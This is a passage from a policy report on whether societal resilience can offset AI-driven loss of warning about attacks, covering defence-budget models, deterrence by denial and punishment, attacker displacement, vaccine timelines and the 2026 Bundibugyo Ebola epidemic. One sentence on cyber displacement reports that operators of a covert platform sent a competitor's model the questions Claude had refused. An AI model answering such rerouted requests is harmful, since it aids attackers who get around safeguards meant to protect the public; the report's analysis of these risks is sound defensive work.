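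It is usually hard to halve a probability that is close to 100 per cent. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so money spent on the second layer, response, would do little good. It would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. An epidemic grows over many steps, which gives more chances to respond. For threats of this kind, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping response teams and plans ready, and ensuring that the crisis can't disable the response. For example, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on computers.

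Their main conclusion is that a society with a large enough budget should invest substantially in all three layers. The first improvements to a layer tend to be the cheapest, so once a society has made them, the next pound may do more good on another layer. A society with a small budget may do best to concentrate on one layer.

In the model, a loss of warning is a reason to spend more in total, but not by itself a reason to move money from warning to resilience. If 2.5 times as many plots get past the authorities, halving the risk in any layer prevents 2.5 times as much expected harm as before. The best division of the money changes only if the loss of warning also changes what a halving costs in one layer relative to the others.

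AI may well make it harder to halve the share of plots that get past the authorities. When 20 per cent get past, the authorities can halve that share by stopping another ten plots in every hundred. When 50 per cent get past, they must stop another 25. If AI has also removed the signs that made plots easy to find, each of those 25 may be harder to stop than before, and resilience would then deserve a larger share of the funding. But if the police can still halve the number of missed plots cheaply, for example by following up tips they already receive, they should do that first.

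The model has acknowledged limits. It does not show how to divide money between different risks, and it ignores interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could delay research on a treatment but might also hinder another attacker. The model was also built for a narrower purpose than reducing expected harm. Its third layer matters only after a global catastrophe, so a government also worried about attacks that kill thousands should give the earlier layers more weight than they would get in a calculation about extinction.

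### Attackers who choose their targets

Unlike asteroids, terrorists may look for the least defended city. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites evidence that after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists turned from hijackings to kidnappings. A defender who protects one site therefore has to count the added danger at the others.

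In a numerical example from Zhuang and Bier's *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007), a government with a single target does best to protect it against terrorists and not against natural disasters. If there is a second target that the attacker likes much more, the government should protect the first one only against natural disasters, because the attacker has lost interest in it. In general, they found that hardening becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows. This favours "all-hazards" measures, which help in any emergency, though Zhuang and Bier stress that their result casts no doubt on intelligence or border security.

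Other models treat intelligence as a shared protection. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analysed how a defender should divide resources when intelligence and border defence can protect every site at once. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compared hardening individual targets with "overarching" measures, which include intelligence, border security, public health and emergency response. Haphuriwat and Bier found little earlier research on this choice. When they applied their model to important sites in Wisconsin, its allocation was in some cases substantially better than the authorities' own.

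Haphuriwat and Bier put intelligence and emergency response in the same category, so this work does not directly compare warning with resilience. It does suggest that resilience can best replace warning when it helps regardless of the target, because intelligence protects every possible target, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a hospital system that can treat victims from any city comes closer to replacing intelligence than concrete barriers around one stadium do.

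*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender of the financial system who divides a budget between detection and prevention. Detection reduces reversible harm but pushes attackers towards the core of the system, where the damage is irreversible. Prevention makes that irreversible damage less likely. Once attackers are capable enough, the defender in this model does best to spend nothing on detection.

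Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues found detection useful, so the two models seem to conflict, but they make different assumptions about what detection does. In the financial model, detection can reduce only reversible harm, and it also redirects the attackers. In an epidemic, earlier detection can prevent deaths, which are irreversible. The financial result is a reason for caution in systems where attackers can easily switch to something worse, but it is not a general reason to stop looking for attacks.

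### Where the break-even rule fails

The rule treats all plots as alike. Suppose that eight of the ten plots are simple and would kill ten people each, while two are sophisticated and would kill 400 each. If the authorities stop both sophisticated plots and six simple ones, 20 people die (assuming again that every unstopped attack succeeds). Suppose they then stop only five plots. If the five they miss are all simple, 50 people die, which is 2.5 times as many, as the rule predicts. If the five include both sophisticated plots, 830 people die, more than 40 times as many. AI could produce something like the second case, because sophisticated plots used to need the most recruits and advisers, the people AI can most easily replace.

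The defences may also fail together. A group skilled enough to avoid notice is probably also better than average at getting past hardened systems, so unstopped attacks may be more likely to succeed than plots in general. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between the stages of an attack.

AI is also unlikely to weaken warning and leave everything else unchanged. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts, and AI systems playing the part of experts, how much AI would help the attackers. In seven of the nine models, help from the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed. If, for example, attempts doubled and the chance of success rose by half while warning fell from 80 to 50 per cent, expected harm would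 be 7.5 times as high, and resilience would have to cut the harm per successful attack by 87 per cent to make up for it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

Small changes in an attacker's chance of success at each step can also add up when an attack has several steps. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, it is about 33 per cent.

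Removing steps could change who attacks. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risks, suggests that when an attack requires many steps, the likeliest culprit is a powerful actor such as a state, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. Some of them would have no links to known terrorists, and such links were the most common first clue in the American plots. Removing steps could therefore both increase attempts and reduce warning. If resilience discourages attackers, it might reduce the number of attempts, and less of it would then be needed to make up for the lost warning.

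A few very large attacks can also account for most of the average. Suppose that nine in ten successful attacks kill 100 people each and the tenth kills 10,000. The average is 1,090 deaths, and a society that saved every life in the smaller attacks would lower it by only 8 per cent. To lower it by 60 per cent, the society would have to save lives mainly in the largest attacks, which societies have had the least practice in handling.

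Righetti's central estimate is 14,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers with AI help, assuming no new safeguards. This is an average over about 99 years in 100 with no such epidemic and one year in which an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people. (These figures do not multiply to exactly 14,000 because they are central estimates from a simulation.) The 90 per cent range for expected deaths runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so the effect of even a large improvement in resilience would be small compared with the uncertainty about the risk.

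Finally, the rule assumes that ten attacks do ten times as much harm as one, but a hospital that copes with 50 extra patients may fail completely with 500. Harm also depends on how often attacks come. Suppose successful attacks become 2.5 times as frequent, going from one every five years on average to one every two years. If recovery takes three years and attacks occur at random, the chance that another arrives before recovery is complete rises from 45 to 78 per cent. That second attack hits a society with empty stockpiles and exhausted staff, so it does more harm than the first.

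The break-even rule treats h, the harm per success, as fixed, but beyond some level of damage or frequency each success makes the next one worse, and some harms allow no recovery at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of how one disaster can lead to another. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft, happened at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

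## Can resilience deter attackers, or only limit the damage?

A society that copes well with attacks may also face fewer of them, because some would-be attackers will see little point in trying. That would make a loss of warning easier to offset. If the share of plots stopped falls from 80 to 50 per cent, harm per successful attack must fall by 60 per cent to keep total harm the same. If resilience also deterred a quarter of would-be attackers, a cut of 47 per cent would be enough. But if those people switched to other attacks that did just as much harm, the required cut would still be 60 per cent.

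### Denial, punishment and the attacker's choice

Around 1960, when the main worry was war with the Soviet Union, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards, for example by bombing the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will fail, for example by stationing enough troops at the border to stop an invasion.

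Criminologists use a simple comparison to describe the same choice. According to Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, a rational offender is more likely to act if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success as the offender sees it, B is the benefit of success and C is the cost of failure.

Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and expects to lose 50 from failure, in whatever units the attacker cares about. With an even chance of success, the attack looks worthwhile because the expected gain (50) exceeds the expected loss (25). Hardening that lowers the chance of success to 25 per cent reverses this, with an expected gain of 25 and an expected loss of 37.5. A threat that triples the loss from failure also reverses it (50 against 75). In this example, hardening can therefore deter the attacker without being perfect, as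 long as it pushes the attacker's estimate of the chance of success below one in three.

If the attacker doesn't mind failing, C is zero and any chance of success is good enough. Denial can then deter the attacker only if the attempt takes money, time or people that the attacker would rather use for something else.

The comparison also assumes that an attack either succeeds or fails, but most attacks can succeed to varying degrees. Clean air and fast treatment might not stop anyone from releasing a pathogen, but they might reduce the deaths from 10,000 to 100. This kind of resilience lowers B but not p, and it lowers B only for an attacker who cares about the number of deaths.

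### Why threats of punishment are weak

A defender can punish only an attacker it has identified. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but doctors may mistake a deliberate epidemic for a natural one. Biberman argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that engineered biological weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they could take countless forms, might go unnoticed at first and might never be traced to a culprit. If attackers expect to be identified only one time in ten, a penalty has to be ten times as severe to weigh as much with them as one they are sure to face.

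Punishment is also difficult when the attackers have no territory. In October 1984 the United States introduced sentences of up to life imprisonment for taking Americans hostage anywhere in the world, and rewards for information about people who attacked American targets. Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that these laws had no statistically detectable effect on attacks against Americans. Most such attacks took place abroad, where the United States depended on other governments to hand over suspects. International conventions against hijacking and attacks on diplomats had no detectable effect either. Military raids had at best a brief effect. After Israeli raids in response to major attacks, terrorism returned to its usual level within nine months, and the American raid on Libya in 1986 led at first to more attacks.

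The threat of prison or retaliation has little effect on someone who plans to die. That person may still care a good deal about the chance of success, because a suicide attacker gets only one attempt. So in principle, denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, could influence some people whom punishment cannot.

Punishment can deter attackers under the right conditions. In the 1960s and early 1970s, many hijackers only wanted to get to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues found that fewer of them tried once Cuba had made hijacking a crime. These hijackers hoped to survive, and the Cuban police could arrest them when they landed. People planning an anonymous cyberattack or epidemic have much less reason to fear punishment.

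### The argument over biological weapons

Two former Pentagon officials, Parthemore and Weber (2021), made the best-known case for denial in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They proposed that the United States make biological attacks with mass effects "so ineffective as to be futile". They argued that COVID-19 had shown most of the necessary tools in action, although political failures had hampered their use. Genetic sequencing could quickly reveal a new pathogen, a step they call early warning and this report calls post-release detection. Rapid tests, protective equipment, stockpiled antibiotics and new vaccines would then limit the damage. Parthemore and Weber saw little need for new programmes, but wanted the government to reverse budget cuts and state openly that deterrence was the purpose. They also wanted the United States to stop using nuclear weapons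 to deter biological attacks, because they considered that policy risky and less likely to work.

Two weeks later Al Mauroni, director of the US Air Force's centre for deterrence studies, published a rebuttal, *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (Mauroni, 2021). He pointed out that the United States had approved vaccines against only two of the ten leading biological warfare agents. Its "early warning" meant detecting a release after 24 to 48 hours, too late to prevent exposure. He thought that, with so many possible agents and hundreds of unprotected cities, the country could never convince an adversary that any biological attack would fail. He therefore wanted to keep the threat of retaliation as the main deterrent.

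Mauroni's facts count strongly against the claim that the defences are already good enough. But he sets the standard too high when he asks that every attack look certain to fail. A cautious government might give up a plan with a one-in-four chance of working, especially if failure would expose it to retaliation.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a policy of denial could do harm. Her essay in Paxton's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) lists five things such a policy requires: fast detection, a health system that can endure a long emergency, a drug industry that can respond quickly, good coordination at every level of government, and the public's cooperation. She argues that COVID-19 showed that the United States and other countries lacked all five. A government that claims to be ready when it isn't may invite the attack it hopes to deter. Other countries may also mistake its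 defensive research for work on weapons, particularly if the military runs it. She still favours better preparation, but as ordinary public health policy under a civilian agency.

To deter attackers, she would rely on "dissuasion", or convincing governments and terrorists that biological weapons are too hard to make. She argues that past programmes struggled mainly because they lacked hands-on expertise, and that AI does not remove the need for it. She wrote in 2024, and two years later several AI developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological misuse. Dissuasion becomes less convincing as AI eases the shortage of expertise, but denial does not depend on weapons being hard to make.

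*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a report from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that the United States already relies too heavily on denial. Diane DiEuliis, who co-wrote the report, develops the argument with James Giordano in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (2026). They call denial important but insufficient, and would add "disruption" and "diminishment", by which they mean interfering with weapons programmes and wearing down an adversary's ability to run them. Their methods include intelligence operations, export controls and sanctions. They also want credible threats of a response. At the report's launch, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for biological defence policy, warned that anyone who uses biological weapons "will regret their choice", according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency,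 which sponsored the research.

Mauroni had described American policy as resting on punishment, so he and the university's researchers seem to disagree about what the policy is. This is partly because governments publicly threaten retaliation but spend much of the money on vaccines, detectors and emergency response. Mauroni doesn't count such programmes as deterrence and calls them "mitigation measures". But an attacker's decision depends on how well the defences are likely to work, whatever the government's purpose in funding them.

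*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls both denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient" against biological threats. It proposes reducing the effects of attacks and speeding up recovery, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack will "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits". The proposed measures include DNA screening, rules for AI models, wastewater monitoring, emergency drug trials and domestic manufacturing. They also include better methods for working out who was responsible, which would make punishment more credible.

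Part of this dispute is about what "denial" means. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define it as keeping an adversary from obtaining a capability or from achieving its objectives by using it. If the objective is mass death, then limiting the number of deaths is denial by that definition, and it is what Parthemore and Weber meant by the term. Denial and resilience contrast only if denial means something narrower, such as blocking the attack itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses a third definition, which includes massive retaliation as well as defence. In the terms used here, "deterrence by resilience" is mostly a form of deterrence by denial, with some prevention and punishment added.

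The writers disagree about substance too. Parthemore and Weber would give up the nuclear threat, which Mauroni would keep. They also differ on whether any affordable set of defences could look strong enough to deter an attacker. There have been too few biological attacks to tell how many people existing defences have deterred.

### Does denial come too late?

DiEuliis and Giordano mainly object that denial is reactive. Detectors may miss a new pathogen, and even the best countermeasures take time to develop, make and distribute. People fall ill in the meantime, so an adversary may expect to achieve something before the response takes effect. They conclude that a response after the event imposes too few consequences on the attacker and creates too little uncertainty.

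The objection is strong against a plan to invent a vaccine after an attack, but much weaker against hardening, since air filters and stockpiled respirators are in place beforehand. Even a response that begins after an attack can discourage it if the attacker expects the response to work. Someone planning to disrupt a city for months has less reason to go ahead if the city has shown that it can recover in days. An adversary who prepares for years and achieves little has also wasted years of work, even if nobody retaliates.

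DiEuliis and Giordano also argue that possible threats are growing in number and variety faster than defences can. That is true of vaccines and drugs that each work against one disease, but less true of pathogen-agnostic defences such as respirators.

Their alternative, disruption, requires a government to know that a weapons programme exists, and intelligence officers are more likely to notice a state laboratory than three people with an AI system. Disruption therefore depends on the kind of warning that AI may be removing. Export controls and DNA screening are partial exceptions, because neither depends on such a warning.

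### Which attackers might a defence deter?

A defence can deter an attacker by denial only if it works well enough to spoil the attack, the attacker knows about it, and the attacker wants the result the defence prevents.

A government that publishes its list of stockpiled vaccines may discourage attacks with the diseases on the list, but it also reveals which diseases are missing. Clean air and respirators are safer to publicise because they protect against many airborne pathogens. Attackers may also misjudge the defences. Even a health service that the government expects to cope will not deter adversaries who remember only the chaos of the 2020 pandemic.

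States are probably the easiest attackers to deter. A government usually wants a military or political advantage, its intelligence services can study an opponent's defences, and it has leaders and territory that the opponent can threaten. Between 2011 and 2015, the United States and South Korea rehearsed their response to a North Korean biological attack in exercises called Able Response. Parthemore and Weber write that one aim was to make North Korea question the value of attacking. Mauroni regards the exercises as an effort to improve health surveillance, not as deterrence, but they could have served both purposes.

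A state also has to consider that an epidemic may spread to its own people. In Paxton's collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that this risk makes highly transmissible pathogens useless as weapons. Resilience in the target country strengthens their argument, since the attacker's population might then suffer more than the target's.

Groups with political aims are harder to predict. If a group wants to force a government out of a territory by causing unbearable losses, resilience reduces its leverage. But many groups want to attract attention or spread fear, and an attack can do both with few casualties. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and alarmed the whole United States. Sandler thinks whoever sent them was exploiting the anxiety that followed the attacks of 11 September. Better treatment might have saved some victims without making the letters any less frightening.

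Attacks can also be so cheap that a group will accept a high risk of failure. The 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost about $400 and did $550 million in damage. Biological attacks have so far demanded much more effort, so denial is more likely to deter attackers, but AI could change that by making attempts easier and success seem more likely.

Resilience prevents the deaths that a mass-casualty attacker wants to cause, but it may not deter the attempt. Such a person may think a small chance of success is better than none, and may have no supporters, territory or future to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for about six years and, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, failed at every stage. Its leaders did not give up on mass killing after these failures, and their deadliest attacks used a nerve agent instead. In the same collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela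 Kane conclude that the best strategy against attackers outside government is to limit their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Against such attackers, a society should rely on resilience to save lives and treat any deterrence as an added benefit.

Extortionists respond to denial for a simpler reason: they want to be paid. A hospital that can restore its records from offline copies has less need to pay criminals who have locked its computers. In an invented example, an attack costs a gang $150,000 to mount and 30 per cent of victims pay $1 million each, so the gang takes $300,000 per attack on average. If backups reduce the share of victims who pay to 10 per cent, the average falls to $100,000 and the gang loses money. But if AI then cuts the cost of an attack to $50,000, attacks become profitable again. Backups also don't help when the gang threatens to publish stolen files.

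Sandler describes a similar logic behind governments' promises never to negotiate with hostage-takers, who would have little to gain if they believed the promise. But virtually every country facing terrorism has broken that promise at some point. Resilience can make a refusal more believable, because a victim who can recover on its own has less reason to give in.

Hijacking for money offers some evidence that failure discourages imitators. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an American airliner with $200,000, and a series of similar hijackings followed. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Robert Holden estimated that each successful American extortion hijacking between 1968 and 1972 led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days, while failed ones led to none. Dugan and colleagues also found, in worldwide data covering a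 much longer period, that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes but not after a cluster of failures.

Holden's estimate implies that extortion hijackings would continue as long as at least half succeeded. If better security pushed the success rate below half, each wave would be smaller than the last. A modest improvement in defence could therefore prevent many attacks, provided criminals hear about failures as readily as about successes.

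### When attackers switch to something else

The classic evidence on displacement comes from airports. American airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) estimated how a measure against one kind of international terrorist attack affected the others, using quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988. In their statistical model, the number of attacks of each kind depends on recent numbers of every kind, and a variable switches on when a new policy begins.

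According to Sandler's later summary, the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft and seven more assassinations. On these figures, total attacks rose by about five per quarter.

Something similar happened when the United States fortified its diplomatic buildings in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the protected compounds increased. Sandler considers the substitute attacks more harmful to society than the ones the security measures prevented.

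Other research supports the pattern but makes the size of the effect less certain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. The review estimated about six fewer hijackings per period and nearly seven more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the combined total. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they overlap heavily and don't independently confirm one another.

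It is also unclear who switched from hijacking to other attacks. Dugan and colleagues found that the security measures reduced hijackings by people without terrorist motives, but did not significantly reduce those by terrorists. People who hijacked planes to get to Cuba are unlikely to have turned to assassination instead, so some of the rise in other attacks may reflect the general growth of terrorism. US State Department figures reproduced by Sandler show that international terrorist attacks averaged about 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and about 400 a year over the next five years. That increase of about 110 a year is larger than the 76 extra hostage-takings and assassinations a year that Enders and Sandler estimated. Their model allows for earlier trends, but it had only five years of data from before the detectors, so its estimate could easily include the effects of something else that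 changed around 1973.

Attackers can also get around a defence without changing their target. Hijackers got past metal detectors by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. Sandler notes that news reports of such tricks help other groups copy them.

For catastrophic attacks, what attackers switch to matters more than how many attacks occur. If clean air and good hospitals lead someone to plan a shooting instead of an epidemic, the result may still be terrible, but society has avoided a much larger disaster. Switching to another city, or to a pathogen that society is less prepared for, would not avert that disaster. Measures that protect many places against many threats leave attackers fewer such alternatives.

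Attackers can also switch countries. From 1998 to 2000, the State Department recorded 480 international terrorist attacks on American interests, only one of them in the United States. Sandler warns that countries may spend too much competing to deflect attacks onto one another. Deflection offers less safety against an epidemic, because a disease released in a poorly defended country can reach the others by air. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poorer ones detect and contain outbreaks.

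No comparable before-and-after measurement seems to exist for cyber defence. Displacement could be greater there, since an attacker who fails to break into one company can try another with little extra effort. The operators of the covert platform that Anthropic investigated did something similar when they sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused. A company that strengthens only its own network may also divert attackers to other companies. But a repair to a program used by thousands of organisations protects all those that install it, so attackers who move from one of them to another still need to find a different flaw.

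## How fast can vaccines and drugs be made and delivered?

When deterrence fails, vaccines and drugs can still save lives if they arrive in time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had succeeded in a large trial. This was the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine against a new disease, but about 1.5 million people had died by then.

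### The COVID-19 timeline

Getting a vaccine to the public takes eight steps, some of which can overlap.

| Step | What happened with COVID-19 | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the pathogen | Chinese scientists publish the sequence on 11 January 2020 | Whether someone takes the right samples and runs the right tests |
| Design a vaccine | Moderna settles on a design by 13 January | Earlier research on related viruses |
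| Make trial doses | Moderna finishes a first batch on 7 February | Factories and quality checks |
| Test safety | The first volunteer receives a dose on 16 March | The human immune system |
| Test efficacy | Two large trials begin on 27 July | How quickly unvaccinated volunteers fall ill |
| Authorise | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December | How much proof regulators want |
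| Manufacture | Companies start making doses for sale before authorisation | Factories and raw materials |
| Distribute | About half the world's population has had a dose by early November 2021 | Money, transport and trust |

Most of the 326 days went on testing. Moderna took two days to design its vaccine and 25 more to make a batch for trials, and the first volunteer received a dose 38 days after that. Trials and regulators' review then took 261 days, or 80 per cent of the total. (These figures combine two vaccines. Moderna's reached volunteers first, but Pfizer and BioNTech's won authorisation first. Both entered large trials on the same day.)

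In early safety trials, called Phase 1, researchers give a vaccine to a small number of healthy volunteers, look for side effects and measure the immune response, which takes weeks to develop. Rare side effects only show up in much larger groups. Researchers must vaccinate about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

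An efficacy trial tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Researchers usually give half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then wait for some of them to fall ill. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 170 had fallen ill by the final analysis, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. If the disease had been ten times rarer, only about 17 people would have fallen ill in the same period, and the researchers would have had to wait longer or recruit more volunteers.

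After authorisation, it took another 11 months for half the world's population to receive a first dose, about as long as authorisation itself had taken. Even then, only about one person in 20 in low-income countries had received one.

### What AI can speed up

AI can shorten design more than any other step, but for Moderna's vaccine, even instant design would have saved only two days out of 326. Design was that fast because years of research into related coronaviruses had already shown which viral protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. For a pathogen from a poorly studied family, design could take months or years, and AI might save much of that time. Better designs should also fail less often, which would avoid delays because each failure can send developers back to an earlier step.

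AI can save smaller amounts of time elsewhere. It can look for unusual patterns in medical records, help researchers choose trial sites where the disease is likely to spread, and draft documents for regulators. But it can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. It may help a factory produce more with the same equipment, but somebody still has to build the factory, train its staff and inspect the product. People who distrust the health service may also refuse a vaccine, however quickly it was designed.

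The long wait for efficacy results is partly a choice. Russia registered a COVID-19 vaccine on 11 August 2020, before a large trial had shown whether it worked. Anyone planning to release a vaccine much faster than in 2020 has to decide what evidence to accept in place of large-trial results.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. For vaccines, "ready" means they have emergency authorisation and factories can produce them at scale. Vaccinating the population would come afterwards.

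COVID-19 vaccine developers took 65 days to reach their first volunteer. At that pace, the 100-day mission would have only 35 days left for all the trials and regulatory review, so it relies on work done before an outbreak. Developers can prepare a platform, which is a standard vaccine into which they insert genetic instructions from the new pathogen. Regulators will then already know much about the safety of the other components. Instead of waiting for volunteers to fall ill, regulators can also look for a correlate of protection, an immune response that reliably predicts whether a vaccine works. Under the US animal rule, they can accept evidence of efficacy from animals when human efficacy trials are impossible or unethical.

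These shortcuts are still rare. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* concluded that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Over the previous year, its scorecard for 13 diseases recorded no new use of the animal rule and no new correlate of protection that experts agreed on. Only one vaccine candidate, for mpox, moved into the last phase of trials, and most others remained in the first. The German company developing the only late-stage test for Marburg virus closed in 2024. The secretariat's summary of the *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* calls treatments a "critical gap", with fewer candidates in development and less money.

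Late-stage trials also depend on outbreaks. Researchers ended a trial of the drug favipiravir against Ebola because the outbreak was waning, which leaves the drug untested when the next outbreak starts.

The case for accepting less evidence in an emergency is strong. Suppose a person has a 5 per cent chance of dying in an epidemic, and an experimental vaccine has a one-in-five chance of giving complete protection. Taking it lowers the person's risk of death by one percentage point, which is 100 times the risk added by a side effect that kills one person in 10,000.

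But promising products can disappoint. In an earlier Ebola trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, patients who received remdesivir died more often than those who received either of two antibody treatments. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat also describes a chikungunya vaccine, available to adults since 2023, that American regulators suspended in August 2025 because of serious side effects, mostly in people over 65. If governments hand out an unproven vaccine without a trial, they may never learn whether it works, and a bad outcome could make people less willing to take the next one. A sensible compromise is to offer the vaccine early to people at high risk, but within a trial.

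### The Bundibugyo epidemic

On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus. It has become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the one in West Africa in 2014–16. The epidemic is natural, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) reported evidence that the virus had newly crossed from animals to people. But the outbreak tested the world's ability to respond to a dangerous pathogen that had no approved vaccine or treatment.

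The virus appears to have spread for months before it was identified. A Deutsche Welle article in allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) reconstructs the early weeks. Genetic sequencing suggests that the outbreak began in February. The Red Cross later reported that fear had been widespread around the town of Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths. The earliest known patient, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April. On 5 May the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of an unknown illness that was killing many people. By 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa had confirmed the virus, and the government declared the outbreak that day.

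Vaccine developers then moved quickly. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, had already set up networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists. It activated them within three days of the international emergency declaration, and within two weeks it was funding three vaccines. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate. Researchers gave the first Phase 1 doses 80 days after the first reported case. That interval was more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though developers had started work on a vaccine before that epidemic began.

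The two leading vaccine candidates against Bundibugyo Ebola use platforms from the COVID-19 pandemic. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains that Oxford's vaccine uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry instructions for making a Bundibugyo surface protein, while Moderna's carries similar instructions as messenger RNA in tiny fat particles. Both had encouraging results in animals and early human trials.

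The efficacy trial, called Tumaini, began in October with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against the more common Zaire type of Ebola. Ervebo might also help against Bundibugyo, because the German research centre HZI's *Antikörper nach Ebola-Impfung neutralisieren aktuelle Bundibugyo-Virusvariante* reports that antibodies from people vaccinated against Zaire neutralise the current Bundibugyo variant. In early November, WHO's advisers recommended adding the Oxford and Moderna vaccines, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first participants received Oxford's vaccine on 30 November. The DRC had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo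 Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

The epidemic has continued since. WHO's latest outbreak report, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), counts 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. The table shows earlier counts alongside the vaccines' progress. The August figures come from *Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths | Progress of the vaccines | Source of the count |
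|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | Developers have their first contracts | WHO |
| 24 August | 5,515 | 2,642 | Two new vaccines are in Phase 1 trials | Cullinan |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | The efficacy trial has not yet begun | WHO |
| 3 November | 10,668 | 5,198 | The efficacy trial is testing Ervebo | WHO |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | Oxford's vaccine joins the trial the next day | Xinhua |
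| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | Moderna's vaccine is due to join | WHO |

Oxford's vaccine entered efficacy testing 199 days after the outbreak was declared. The COVID-19 vaccines entered large trials 198 days after the sequence was published, so this part of the process was no faster in 2026 than in 2020. However, the developers in 2026 worked in much harder conditions and had far less money.

If an effective vaccine had been ready on day 100, 24 August, and had stopped every later infection at once, it would have prevented at most 7,035 of the 12,550 cases recorded by 2 December, or 56 per cent. That is slightly less than the 60 per cent cut in harm needed to compensate if the share of plots stopped fell from 80 to 50 per cent. The proportion prevented will rise if the epidemic goes on, but no real vaccine could have worked perfectly or reached everyone on the same day.

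### Why the response took so long

Poor surveillance caused the longest delay before the response began. The virus had probably been spreading for nearly three months when the government declared the outbreak. Developers then took about as long to get a vaccine into volunteers. Health workers mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). GeneXpert, the most common frontline testing system in the response, also couldn't identify the virus, because it detects the Zaire species of Ebola but not Bundibugyo.

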